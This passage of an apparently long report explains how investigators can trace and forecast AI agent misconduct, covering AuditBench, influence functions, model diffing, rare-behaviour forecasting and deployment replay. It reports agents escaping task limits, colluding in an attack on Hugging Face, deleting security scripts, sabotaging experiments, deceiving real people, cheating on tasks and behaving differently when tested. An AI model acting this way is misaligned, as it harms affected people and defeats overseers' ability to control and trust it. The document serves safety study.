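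A readout with no sign of a problem doesn't rule one out, either. The lens can identify only concepts that can be expressed as a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The representations it reads account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The paper acknowledges that a well-practised bad behaviour might not involve these representations at all, much as a driver changes gear without thinking.

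The lens could still help explain the Hugging Face attack, where agents wrote mostly about the scorer but may have been following the group. OpenAI could apply it to the transcripts at the point where each agent turned to Hugging Face, and check whether it shows words about the other agents when the written reasoning does not mention them. OpenAI could then weaken the directions for those words and count how many agents still join the attack. Doing this for the internal research model would require OpenAI to restore the weights it encrypted.

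### Do these tools beat plain questioning?

Examples chosen by a tool's developers cannot show how often the tool helps. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AuditBench*, using 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To implant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using two methods, one of which worked better.

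An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the model's behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and every set included ordinary chat.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answers, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
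| Having the model write the user's next message, in many generated settings | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many generated texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. The five white-box tools, which do need it, raised the average success rate only for the easiest group, from 40.2% to 46.9%. The models in that group were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The white-box tools made little difference to models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about four points when the training against confession was stronger.

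White-box tools had some clear successes. In one group of models hostile to AI regulation, questioning alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But generating many openings for the model's answers raised it to 15.

Part of the problem was that the investigator failed to follow up a good clue. In a model that wrote the expected test answers directly into its code, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty made matters worse, because they confessed to misconduct they had never learned and the investigator pursued these false leads. Anyone investigating a real incident should be wary of confessions obtained by steering.

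These results are a good reason to start with questions and reruns, which take less effort and usually find more. They are weaker evidence about what white-box tools can do after an incident. The investigator in AuditBench had no incident to explain and had to find one unknown behaviour among countless possibilities. The engineer with the deleted script knows what happened and needs to choose between two or three explanations, which is a much easier task for a probe. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the clues.

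AuditBench may also overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that short, narrow training tends to leave a few readable traces in a model. A behaviour that emerges over months of ordinary training may be spread more thinly through the model. Consistent with this, Anthropic could not tie the growth of bad behaviour during Mythos Preview's training to particular features, partly because the same feature had different effects at different stages. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better.

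### Findings that outsiders cannot repeat

These methods require a model's weights, or at least a way to read and change its activations, so most outside investigators cannot use them on the models behind recent incidents. AISI's researchers could try probes and autoencoders in the sandbagging game because the models came from Llama, whose weights are public. For its tests of three Claude models, AISI describes only simulated tasks and questions put to the models. It notes that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which behavioural tests could miss. Investigators with access to the model's activations might be able to detect this.

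Nearly everything public about what Claude models represented during their misconduct comes from Anthropic, their developer. The company has published findings that reflect badly on its models, which counts in its favour, but it also chose the transcripts, trained the autoencoders, wrote the labels and decided which steering tests to run. An outsider could check much of this without access to the weights if Anthropic ran tests using transcripts and activation directions that the outsider chose, and returned the results.

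## Which part of training produced the behaviour?

Suppose reruns and probes have shown that the coding agent recognised the security team's script and deleted it because the script slowed the program down. The engineer still doesn't know why this model put speed ahead of a security tool, when another model might have left the script alone and reported the delay. To find out, somebody has to look at how the developer trained the model.

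Anthropic faces a similar question about its models' break-ins. It found two problems that recurred across several incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Identifying these tendencies goes further than explaining a single action, but it doesn't establish where they came from.

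The answer affects how the behaviour can be fixed. A company that knows only why the agent deleted this script can block that deletion. A developer that finds a scoring program which rewarded fast code regardless of side effects can correct the scoring and retrain. That should also stop the agent from deleting backup jobs, log writers and other slow programs that nobody thought to protect by name. The developer will also know to check its other models trained with the same scoring program.

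The cause could lie in any of several training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training gives it pairs of answers and makes the accepted one more likely than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more common.

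### Influence functions

The obvious way to find out whether a training example affected the behaviour is to retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for each of hundreds of thousands of examples is impractical. Training data attribution methods estimate the result without retraining, and the classic one is the influence function.

Let $L(z)$ be the loss on a training example $z$, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. Let $f$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability that the agent writes the deletion command at that point in the transcript. If the developer had given $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training, the behaviour score would have changed at the rate

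$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} \approx -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights against this gradient, hence the minus sign. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this curvature. The example $z$ can move the weights a long way where the average loss is nearly flat, but barely at all where it curves sharply, because the loss on the other examples would rise quickly. The gradient $\nabla f$ then converts the movement of the weights into a change in the behaviour.

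Suppose a toy model has one parameter, with $\nabla f = 2$, $H = 4$ and $\nabla L(z) = -0.6$. The influence is $-(2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times -0.6) = 0.3$, so giving $z$ more weight in training makes the behaviour more likely. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so with 1,000 examples the score would fall by only 0.0003.

A real model has too many weights for this calculation. With 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far more than any computer can store. Investigators also need the gradient for every training example, and each gradient has 7 billion entries.

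The formula's assumptions are a more serious problem than the amount of computation it needs. It assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models well before that, and $H$ may then have no usable inverse. It also describes the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight, so it can be badly wrong about the effect of removing thousands of examples. If the training data contain 500 near-copies of a bad example, each copy has a small influence, because the other 499 would have produced much the same model. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to reweight, because the model generates its own attempts, and removing one changes the model that produces all the later ones.

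Cheaper methods keep only part of the formula. Some treat each layer of the model separately, which makes $H$ much smaller. Others leave out $H$ and add up the effects of individual training steps. A step on $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, and therefore changes the behaviour score by roughly

$$-\,\eta\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

Researchers calculate this at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights the developer saved during training. This version doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss. Random projection can compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.

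Skipping the gradients and searching for training examples that resemble the behaviour takes even less compute. But an example can resemble a behaviour and still discourage it. For instance, an example in which an agent refuses to delete a monitoring script would look very similar to the incident.

### Tracing a harmful habit in OLMo 2

Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 avoids this problem by comparing differences between answers. It traced a behaviour that arose unintentionally in preference training, whereas most tests of attribution methods use data that researchers have poisoned. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused requests such as writing a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

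To describe the change, the researchers collected 150 harmful requests with such instructions, where the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one complied. They had the earlier checkpoint read both answers and averaged its activations over each. Subtracting the refusal's average from the compliant answer's average, and then averaging over the 150 requests, gave a behaviour vector $b$. They did the same for every pair in the preference data, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's to get a vector $d_z$. The score of a training pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

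$$s(z) = \frac{b \cdot d_z}{\lVert b \rVert\, \lVert d_z \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 if the pair pushed the model in the direction it actually moved, and negative if the pair pushed it the other way.

In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The five lowest-scoring pairs were the reverse. The researchers then edited the data, repeated the preference training from the same starting point and tested each new model on 120 requests from real users' conversations.

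| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

The retraining makes this much better evidence than a ranking alone. Removing about 8% of the data eliminated most of the behaviour, so those pairs together were a large part of its cause. More than a third of the harmful answers remained, so the pairs weren't the whole cause.

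The larger fall after swapping the labels is harder to interpret. Goodfire suggests that the pairs were systematically mislabelled. But swapping the labels also adds 30,000 examples that train the model to refuse, and these could suppress harmful answers whatever had caused them. Some of the original labels are not obviously wrong. One of the top five pairs rewards a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many people would consider acceptable. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's score on a maths test, while removing the pairs did not.

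Goodfire compared its probe's ranking with one from LESS, a gradient-based method, and one from GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic each accepted answer was than the rejected one. Both worked better than the probe when the researchers removed a small number of pairs, but the probe worked better when they removed 30,000. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini, not counting the work of building the probe. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers built it from requests with the same unusual format as the behaviour, while GPT-5-mini rated toxicity in general.

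Investigators would need to change the method before using it on an incident like the deleted script. Reinforcement learning does not use accepted and rejected answers, although investigators could compare high-scoring and low-scoring attempts at the same task. Agents' transcripts are also very long. A single deletion would barely affect an average over a million tokens, so investigators would have to average over only the few steps around it.

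### Comparing the model before and after

Goodfire could start from preference training because the makers of OLMo 2 had published checkpoints from before and after it. Investigators with more checkpoints can narrow the search further by running the same test on different checkpoints. If they have 64 checkpoints and the behaviour persists once it appears, they need to test only about six of them to find where it began. They can then concentrate on the data and rewards from that stretch of training.

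This works less well if the behaviour grows slowly, or if something changes inside the model before its behaviour does. For example, the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues studied became more active before the models' test scores showed any misalignment, so an investigator who relied on behaviour would have dated the change too late.

Model diffing looks for such internal changes by comparing the activations or weights of two versions of a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it on 33 models that researchers had trained for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking. They gave each model and its original version the first few words of 10,000 ordinary web pages and averaged the difference in activations at each position:

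$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of}\ \big(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big).$$

When the researchers converted the differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to what the model had learned, even though the web pages were unrelated to the training. For a model trained on number sequences that made it prefer cats, the top ten words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI investigator identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models when it had these results and five questions, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but not the results.

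Minder and colleagues present this success mainly as a warning. When every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by keeping that theme slightly active constantly, which makes the trace easy to find. Broad training in how to hold a conversation left little or no trace. Adding even one unrelated text for every ten narrow examples weakened the trace considerably, although some models learned the false facts less well. These results support Sheshadri and colleagues' concern about tests on narrowly trained models, including their own AuditBench.

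*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two newer methods on the 56 models of AuditBench, also with mixed results. The first subtracts the original model's weights from the trained model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. It clearly improved on earlier methods for models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from example conversations. The second compares the two models' predictions and highlights words that the trained model has become more likely to use but still rarely writes. This method performed about as well as the first and doesn't require access to the weights.

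Even when the difference between two versions is clear, investigators know only what changed. To find the training examples responsible, they still need something like Goodfire's ranking, followed by retraining.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

OpenAI looked for the origins of the Hugging Face attack by searching records of past training and tests. It first used what it had learned from the incident to make AI monitors better at spotting similar behaviour, then had them review the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of runs.

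The search found cases in which training had rewarded agents for breaking out of a task's limits. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test with its own inputs but could not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original library, copied the library into its answer and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent had briefly questioned whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a website with no way to set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI says that cases like this also earned a reward.

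The agent could not complete the second task as intended, and such tasks can reinforce cheating especially strongly. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the push towards repeating an attempt is proportional to its reward minus the average reward for that task. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts cheat successfully and earn a reward of 1. If no honest attempt can succeed, the average is 0.02 and each cheat gets a push of 0.98. If 90% of the honest attempts succeed, the average is about 0.9, so each cheat gets a push of only about 0.1, as does each honest success. A few broken tasks could therefore reinforce cheating as much as many working ones. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken training tasks but cannot catch them all at the scale of its training.

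The searches also showed that probing of the environment outside a task's limits became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the internal research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted these forms on an enlarged scale, so they were probably still a small share of the total.

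OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in July. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to collaborate.

### What only a retraining could settle

OpenAI's records show that training sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour, and that the behaviour became more common during at least one run. Reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded actions more common, so the rewards probably explain part of the rise. But the published trend could have other explanations.

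The model was becoming more capable, and a more capable model finds more flaws to probe. The mix of tasks may also have changed. The environment certainly changed, because OpenAI trained the internal research model in May and June, while agents were using the package store as a message board and sharing ways to reach the internet. A later agent may have probed more because it had read an earlier agent's instructions, even if its weights made it no more inclined to probe. OpenAI could check this with fairly little effort by running early and late checkpoints on the same tasks in a clean environment with no messages. If the late checkpoints still probed more, the change would have to be in the model.

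That test would not show which part of training had changed the model. To find that out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training from a checkpoint saved before the rise, with one thing altered.

| Possible cause | OpenAI's evidence | Change to make in a repeat of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for probing | Rewarded cases, and a rising rate in part of one run | Exclude attempts that involve probing |
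| Training in collaboration | Rare cases of improvised communication without the official tool | Leave out the tasks that use the tool |
| Tasks with no intended solution | Cases in which agents got round a broken task | Repair or remove the broken tasks |

OpenAI would need to train each version several times, because training varies by chance, and compare it with one that excludes an equal number of ordinary attempts. It would then put the resulting models in a sealed copy of the July test and count how many try to break out. OpenAI's account of the training origins does not describe such an experiment.

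The monitor will miss some of the probing attempts that investigators try to exclude. These will still earn rewards, so the training may favour probing that the monitor doesn't recognise. Investigators should therefore judge the new models by their actions in the network logs, or with a different monitor.

Even a clear result would not show how large the effect was in July. Agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and a message board full of advice, which might have led a model without this training history to join the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did take part and made up a small share of the attackers, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they joined at a low rate, because the company has not published how many agents of each model it launched.

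OpenAI is changing its training to address all the suspected causes. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also plans to filter AI-generated training data more strictly. Making these changes together is sensible if the aim is to produce a safer model soon. But if the next model behaves better, OpenAI won't know which change was responsible, and it could later drop the one that mattered.

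No independent investigator has examined these questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR proposed an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to test the effect of removing parts of the data. METR's later agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to correct it. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration might explain why agents accepted each other's assignments, but METR could not investigate this. OpenAI also redacted from METR's report some context about how it had trained and used the internal research model. METR's team had six days on site, and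 METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

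## Will the model do it again, or do something worse?

The engineer with the deleted script can't wait for a full search for the cause in training before deciding whether to switch the agent back on. Three risks matter to that decision. The agent may delete the same script again if given the same task. It may do something similar elsewhere, such as removing a backup job that slows down another team's program. Or it may do something different and worse, such as forging the logs that the security team reads. Rerunning the task can give a fairly precise estimate of the first risk. The other two depend more on why the agent acted, and there is less evidence about them.

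### The same act in the same conditions

If an agent misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in $N$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

A rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 10% chance over 100 runs and a 95% chance over 3,000.

The same reasoning shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose the engineer reruns the task $n$ times and the agent never deletes the script. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives roughly

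$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean reruns, the engineer can be 95% confident that the deletion rate is below 0.3%. But if the company then runs the agent 30,000 times, a rate of 0.3% would mean 90 expected deletions. To lower that upper limit to one expected deletion, the engineer would need 90,000 clean reruns. Running an agent 30,000 times is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests.

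AISI's *Incident Report* describes one of the few real incidents for which the number of runs is known. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

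Ten cases in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. Even at a rate of 4.5%, another 122 independent runs in the same conditions would have a 99.6% chance of producing at least one more case. But 8.2% is an average, and the rates differ greatly between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
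| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

A forecast for a new batch of Mythos 5 runs should therefore start from 21% and allow for any repairs to the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Correcting the prompt will probably lower the rate, but not to zero, because AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

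Another condition is how much work the agent may do. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board, and some of the July budgets were far larger than any OpenAI offers customers. An investigator who saves money by giving the agent a smaller budget in the reruns could easily underestimate the risk.

### When one run affects another

These calculations assume that the runs don't affect each other, which wasn't true of AISI's test. One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one, and the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

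Suppose a company launches 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of attacking another company. If they act independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one attack, usually by one or two agents. If 99 of them copy the first, there is only a 1% chance of an attack, but if one happens, all 100 agents will take part. The average number of attackers is one in both cases, so the company can't tell from the average which danger it faces.

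Copying also reduces what a clean test can prove. If 100 agents that copy one another all behave well, the company has only one independent observation, which rules out only misbehaviour rates above 95%. Investigators should count each separate batch of agents as one observation, and clear away everything a batch leaves behind before starting the next.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined the Hugging Face attack. They recruited one another and read the same messages, so the incident is only one observation of how often such a group turns to an attack. If the agents had been independent, the margin of error for the participation rate would be under three percentage points.

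Rerunning one agent in a clean sandbox can't fill this gap, because there are no other agents there to recruit it. Investigators would need to run whole groups of agents repeatedly in a sealed copy of the test. That would be expensive, since METR found that many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens each.

### Forecasting events too rare to observe

Few companies can do 90,000 reruns for every behaviour that worries them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate rare risks from much smaller tests. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely the model is to misbehave when it receives that prompt. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, but a prompt that got a harmless answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. Researchers can estimate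 this probability by generating many answers to the prompt, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then divides $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same amount. They estimate the constants from the ten worst prompts in the test and extend the line to larger numbers. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase halves $-\ln Q(n)$.

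| Prompt that ranks as the worst in | Chance that the model misbehaves | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly find nothing here, yet a deployment 100 times larger would probably include a prompt that works about a third of the time. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer across all of them is

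$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

When every $p_i$ is equal, this is the formula for repeated runs.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts, made forecasts from a small share of them and compared the forecasts with the rest. Some of the prompts tried to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological substances. When the researchers used 900 of these to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Overestimates are safer than underestimates here, though they could lead a company to hold back a harmless model.

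The researchers also tested forecasts of misaligned choices. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when no system prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a company would most need a forecast.

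A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does as an agent. The method also assumes that the prompts in the test and in the deployment come from the same source, so it can forecast the effect of more prompts of the same kind but not of new kinds. To use it on an agent, investigators would have to estimate the chance of the bad action from hundreds of starting points. They could save effort by restarting each run shortly before the critical step, but they would also need to know how often an agent reaches that point.

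### Replaying real conversations

Realistic starting points can come from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a chat model. Researchers take recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one just before an answer and have the new model write that answer. An AI grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model to see how well the first count predicted the second.

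OpenAI has tested replay on several releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be about 15 or 7. Replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of the 13.

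The results were weaker for GPT-5.4, where replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay gave the better estimate for only three of the nine rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but for eight of the 11 that changed by more.

Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimate that a perfect replica would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. A company using the actual forecast to decide whether it had fixed the problem would still have been badly misled. The GPT-5.4 forecast was also not a strict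 test of prediction before release, because the researchers had updated their software after the model came out, although they finalised the forecast before looking at the results.

Replay works only for fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says it cannot measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The method also generates one answer per conversation, whereas the agents' attack on Hugging Face developed over days.

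OpenAI uses a second model to simulate tool responses so that it can replay agents' work safely. It tested this on 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, giving the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool responses. Another model, used to distinguish the simulations from the originals, did little better than guessing. Investigators could use the same technique to replay an incident.

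Outside investigators usually have no access to a developer's conversations. OpenAI tested whether they could make forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Outsiders could therefore make useful, though rougher, forecasts for ordinary chat models.

### Models that recognise a test

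Replayed conversations also look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of genuine conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

Clean reruns are weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the coding agent realises it is in a test in 80% of the engineer's 1,000 reruns, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 200 reruns show how it behaves when it believes the job is real. The highest plausible deletion rate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, so 30,000 real jobs could include as many as 450 deletions. The engineer won't know which 200 reruns those are, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

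A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models realised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. Something similar may have happened in a simulated AI company built by Lynch and colleagues, where an agent had to run an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, more than any other model, and it also most often wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show whether the suspicion made any difference.

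AISI has the same difficulty interpreting its ten runs. It cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they mostly thought it was fiction, the 21% rate for Mythos 5 may be too high for jobs that the model knows are real. Rerunning the tests with clear evidence that the people are real, while letting the agent reach only simulated people, would help to check this.

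### The next version of the model

Even a reliable forecast may apply only to the model version that investigators tested. In the same simulated company, Lynch and colleagues counted how often different versions of Claude Opus changed or blocked the experiment without permission but told the team.

| Version | Runs with a disclosed intervention, out of 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
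| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 43% to 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3% to 30% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 11% to 47% |

The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the later rise could be. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so another version may have scored low because the details were less suited to triggering the behaviour in that version.

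Later versions don't always behave better. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI measured. A company that can rerun an incident from what it saved should repeat the test on each new version. For the Hugging Face attack, the practical question is how OpenAI's later models will behave, because the company never intended to release the internal research model and has since deactivated it.

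### From one kind of misconduct to another

The engineer's third worry is that an agent willing to delete a security script might also forge logs. The deletion may be evidence of that risk, because training a model in one kind of bad behaviour can produce others. Betley and colleagues (2025) named this effect emergent misalignment.

When Vaugrante and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, the models' average harmfulness score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 0.39. The researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and counted only the worst of ten responses to each, so these scores overstate how harmful the models would be in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how far the harm can spread than of how often it would occur.

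The results also varied widely between models. Retraining on correct answers lowered the largest trivia model's score from 0.80 to 0.18. The smallest model trained on insecure code scored only 0.21 before retraining on secure code and 0.23 after. A developer can't assume that correcting the original habit will remove all the other behaviours that came with it.

Learned cheating is closer to the incidents of 2026. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. The model cheated, and in tests it also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with attackers, although nobody had rewarded it for either. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that a reward-hacking model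 was more prone to deceive and that its "toxic persona" feature was more active.

OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating too, so investigators have good reason to look for other misconduct in the models behind the Hugging Face attack. But the experiments don't show how much they would find, because the experimenters deliberately taught their models a bad habit and in some cases trained them on little else.

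Other cases suggest that misconduct can be limited to narrow circumstances. Singh told Gemini 3 Pro to use only one particular tool, and the model broke this rule when the tool was faulty. It stopped doing so once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed, much as the shutdown behaviour disappeared when researchers clarified the priorities. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, even with prompts meant to prevent it, but that most of the cheating disappears when the model plays against a person. A habit that is hard to remove in one setting may therefore not extend to settings where someone else would lose by it.

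The risk of a worse act thus depends heavily on whether the first one came from a broad tendency. Let $b$ be the probability that it did, and let $g_b$ and $g_n$ be the chances of a worse act in some tempting situation if the cause is broad or narrow. The overall chance is

$$P(\text{worse act}) = b\,g_b + (1-b)\,g_n.$$

With invented values of $b = 10\%$, $g_b = 5\%$ and $g_n = 0.01\%$, the result is about 0.5%, and 98% of it comes from the possibility of a broad tendency. Rerunning the original deletion more times would barely change this estimate unless the reruns helped to explain the cause.

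Investigators can also test for worse acts directly. They could give the coding agent a series of jobs in which the slow program is a log writer, then a backup, then a safety alarm, and see at which job the behaviour stops. The essay similarly suggests searching for the most harmful conditions under which the behaviour still occurs.

A single run at each step would not be enough to show where the model's limit is, because its behaviour can vary between runs. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run it sent the investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a file, but refused to rewrite the board's minutes to make the payment look approved. In a second run it refused to send the notice. In a third it told the company's lawyer what it had found and later warned the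 investors, after the founder had told it to stop.

METR could not investigate whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have gone further, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier proposed that investigators ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. The agents METR studied directed their deception at an automated scorer. About two weeks after the attack, Mythos 5 tried to deceive real people in AISI's test. Mythos 5 comes from a different developer, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what OpenAI's agents would have done, but it shows that attempts by models to deceive real people are no longer hypothetical.

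### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have helped?

OpenAI says, based on three experiments, that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the attack. If so, the same behaviour would be less likely to cause harm in its public products. METR did not assess the experiments because the effectiveness of safeguards was also outside its agreement.

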